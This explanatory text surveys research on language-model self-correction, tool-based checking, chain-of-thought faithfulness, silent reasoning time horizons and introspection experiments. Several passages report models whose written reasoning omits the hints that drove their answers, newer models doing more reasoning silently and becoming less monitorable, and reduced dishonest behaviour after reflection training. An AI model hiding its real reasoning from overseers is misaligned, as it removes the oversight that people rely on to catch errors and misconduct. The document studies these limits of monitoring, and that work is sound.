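For the last column, the researchers checked the model's answers against the correct ones and ended the review as soon as the model was right, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the earlier, more favourable results had relied on this kind of help, even though a model that already had the correct answer would not need to review its own.

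Having several copies of GPT-3.5 debate by criticising one another was less accurate than simply taking the most common of several independent answers. With nine answers to each question, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and taking the most common answer reached 88.2%.

These models had no special training in reviewing their work. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash such training. The model answered each competition maths problem twice, and training rewarded it for getting the second answer right, with extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one:

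| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers fixed, as a share of all problems | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers broken, as a share of all problems | 15.8% | 1.4% |

After training, the model fixed only slightly more wrong answers. Most of the improvement in reviewing came from leaving correct answers unchanged. The model received no feedback during the test, but its training had used the correct answers throughout.

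In 2025, similar rewards produced models that reason at much greater length. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model began to re-examine its earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. We can't tell from the higher score how much this rechecking contributed, since the model could also have become better at getting steps right the first time.

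The second explanation seems to account for much of the gain. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They found that the text each model wrote after first reaching a possible answer mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. Stopping the models earlier reduced reasoning tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The study does not rule out corrections made before the first possible answer, such as noticing the mistake in step 2 before writing step 3.

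Models can also fail to correct mistakes they are able to recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but continued from the identical error in their own answer. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 models without long-reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

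When Sun and colleagues inserted "Wait, let me double check" into every solution, accuracy fell by 30.5 points. Most of those solutions were already right. Tsui's result looks like the opposite, but every text in Tsui's main test contained an error, so there were no right answers to break. Training matters too. When a model that has learned from long worked solutions is about to stop, adding "Wait" can lead it to recheck its answer and often to fix a wrong step.

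Results from 2026 give little reason to rely on simply asking a model to check again. In Goel and colleagues' tests on planted errors, this corrected no answers, and the retries that Yuan and colleagues tried barely helped. Both groups used small models, so their results are weaker evidence about the largest reasoning models than about the method.

### Checking against tests and tools

A model can check its work much more reliably when something outside it supplies a result. In the crate example, a calculator would return 322 for 14 × 23 regardless of the model's weights. A weighing platform under the van would detect the overload without any reasoning.

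It is easy to measure how much test results help a model correct its own programs, because a computer can run the code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models explain and revise their own programs. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points when the models could run tests and read the results, and by 2 to 3 points on a set of database queries without tests. The tasks also differed, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

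A test that covers a single step also helps to locate the fault. A failed check on "14 × 23" places the error in step 2, whereas an overloaded van could have many causes. But a tool checks only what someone gives it, so the calculator would confirm 14 × 23 = 322 even if the van were carrying 15 crates.

### Whether the text reports the computation

Correcting a written step helps only if the model used that step to reach its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a clear example of a mismatch. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, but when researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had not carried a 1, so if the path for the last digit had failed, an engineer checking this explanation would have looked for the error in a step the model never performed.

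Haiku wrote that explanation after answering, so the explanation may have played no part in the calculation. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to influence it, but can still omit a decisive influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note attributing one answer to a professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

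Further training that rewarded right answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first. The improvement levelled off when the hint appeared in its reasoning in 28% of cases on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

A model can easily use such hints without writing anything, because it only has to copy a letter. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR replaced them with clues that the models could use only by working something out, and the models then almost always showed their working in the text. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it, and that a short step the model can do silently may not appear in the text.

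An engineer can test whether the model uses a written step by changing that step and letting the model continue. If the model still writes 498 in step 3 after the engineer corrects step 2 to 322, it didn't get that total from the written step 2. An unchanged final answer is harder to interpret. Gemma 2 9B usually reached the right answer despite the errors Jia and Mu had planted in its reasoning, but it could have either ignored the text or corrected it.

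### How much newer models do without writing

If models write their reasoning down only when they have to, the amount they can do silently limits what the text can reveal. Researchers measure this amount with a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's time horizon at roughly three minutes, based on 43 benchmarks. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019.

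GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke with that trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, that increase would take about three years. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it.

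A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, shows how uncertain such figures are. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst deals with this:

| Method | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra scores zero on them | 19 minutes |
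| Leave out the benchmarks on which scores no longer vary | 9 minutes |

The analysis gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that the data don't support the assumed zeros, since Astra might solve many tasks of two to four hours. The raw scores are firmer evidence. On competition maths without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra got 77%. The ability is also very uneven. Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the puzzles in KenKen, a similar number game.

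A further test separated the benefit of extra tokens from the benefit of their content. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each maths question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning about the problem, but the model computes new activations at each one and can use these activations for intermediate results. Text can therefore help a model reason even when a reader can learn nothing from it.

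The post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports results on questions with unstated intermediate steps, like the earlier one about the capital of the country that sushi came from. Without reasoning tokens, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the post, Astra probably could not have answered most of the questions without going through every step internally.

OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has noted a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2. The AI Security Institute has tracked several properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

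General progress seems to be part of the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes in architecture. The researchers treat this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

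The reasoning that remains in the text can also be harder to follow. The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models. It was generally understandable but contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

None of these measurements counts ordinary mistakes that went unrecorded, so they don't show how many errors a reader of the text would now miss. Silent calculation would probably make errors harder to repair. In the crate problem, a model that can do the whole sum silently may write only "the load fits", which leaves no step 2 to correct. The engineer could ask for the working, but the model might then calculate the answer again, and the new text would not show where the first attempt had gone wrong. This should be less of a problem in longer tasks, because the model still needs to write at least some of the steps.

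### Whether a model can report its own activations

When a model's written reasoning leaves something out, the model might still be able to report it on request. But it is hard to tell a real report from a plausible guess, because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing descriptions of an inner state whether or not they match its activations.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by putting a known concept into the activations:

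1. Record a model's activations for a word such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
2. Tell the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector while the model processes the question and writes its reply.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before naming the concept, and then names it correctly.

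The last condition matters because a strong "bread" vector makes the model more likely to write "bread". If the word came first, the model could infer the injection by reading its own reply.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never falsely reported one. Weak injections usually had no effect on its report, while very strong ones could produce garbled or fixated replies.

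An ability this unreliable would make a poor error monitor by itself. It would miss most errors, and 100 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, false alarms could outnumber real reports if errors were rare.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to detecting a departure from a plan. The researchers put an unsuitable word into the model's reply, then asked the model whether the word was intended. It normally answered that the word was an accident. When they also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, the model more often answered that the word was intended, and sometimes gave a made-up reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, as well as on whether the word suited the text. A fault that corrupts those activations could thus make a wrong output look intended.

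Researchers later reproduced the main effect in open models but disagreed about how to interpret it. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) also reported a 20% success rate, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by offering the concept as one of several choices. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

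Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, found that models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, the error probes described earlier can indicate that something has gone wrong without showing what.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across a variety of prompts. The paper traced detection to a computation spread over many directions, which a general tendency to answer "yes" would not explain. Suppressing the directions involved in refusals made the models report injections much more often, so some of the failures may come from a trained reluctance to make such claims.

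The Jacobian lens helps explain which internal states a model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered, and when the researchers swapped that pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. Claude also identified "lightning" and many other concepts when the researchers injected them in a form the lens can read. It was less able to report patterns the lens cannot read, which make up most of the activation.

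All these tests use a state that somebody inserted. A real mistake may not involve an unusual state. If the robot had misread a Leeds postcode as a Bristol one, it could report its activations accurately and still answer "Bristol".

### Training what the model would say if interrupted

Even an accurate internal assessment doesn't always change a model's behaviour. When researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin an argument against its own preference, the word "BUT" appeared in its activations, yet the model usually continued the argument. Counterfactual reflection training, a method from July 2026, is a possible way to connect internal assessments to behaviour.

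The idea follows from the finding that Claude reasons partly with representations of words it might say later. If that is right, changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it handles the situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything. The researchers tested this in three stages:

1. They interrupted the model partway through a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions.
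2. They trained it to give reflections that expressed ethical principles such as honesty. They did not train it on how to carry out the task itself.
3. They tested it on tasks without any interruption or request to reflect.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the rate of dishonest behaviour in these tests fell, and that words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens readout while the model worked. When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared.

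A likely explanation is that the model produces a reflection using activations from the part of the task it has already completed, so training on the reflection can also change how it computes those activations. In an uninterrupted run, the model still computes the changed activations and can use them to choose its next action.

The removal test makes this more convincing. Without it, one could argue that the training had only made the model more cautious in some way unrelated to the reflections. But removing a representation can also disturb other computations that use the same directions, so the result is evidence that the new representations contributed to the effect, but doesn't show that they caused all of it.

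One appealing way to correct errors would be to train the model to say, if interrupted after step 2, "I wrote 312, but 14 × 23 is 322." Even when uninterrupted, the model might then have that assessment available while choosing its next step, and go back to correct the product. This would use the specific answer the model found, whereas steering with a general "correctness" direction doesn't supply one.

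The published experiment does not test this. Honesty is a general principle that can be expressed in the same few words for almost every task, whereas an error report has to be specific to each mistake and should be absent when there is none. Training on such reports might just teach the model to report errors even where there are none, and it would then change right answers to wrong ones, as untrained reviewers do. The training also could not supply information the model never had, such as an unreadable digit in a smudged postcode.

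An engineer could test whether a model can learn to check its own reasoning by planting errors in half of a set of worked solutions and training the model on truthful reflections for all of them, including "no mistake so far" for the sound ones. The engineer would then give the model new problems, let it work without interruption, and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.
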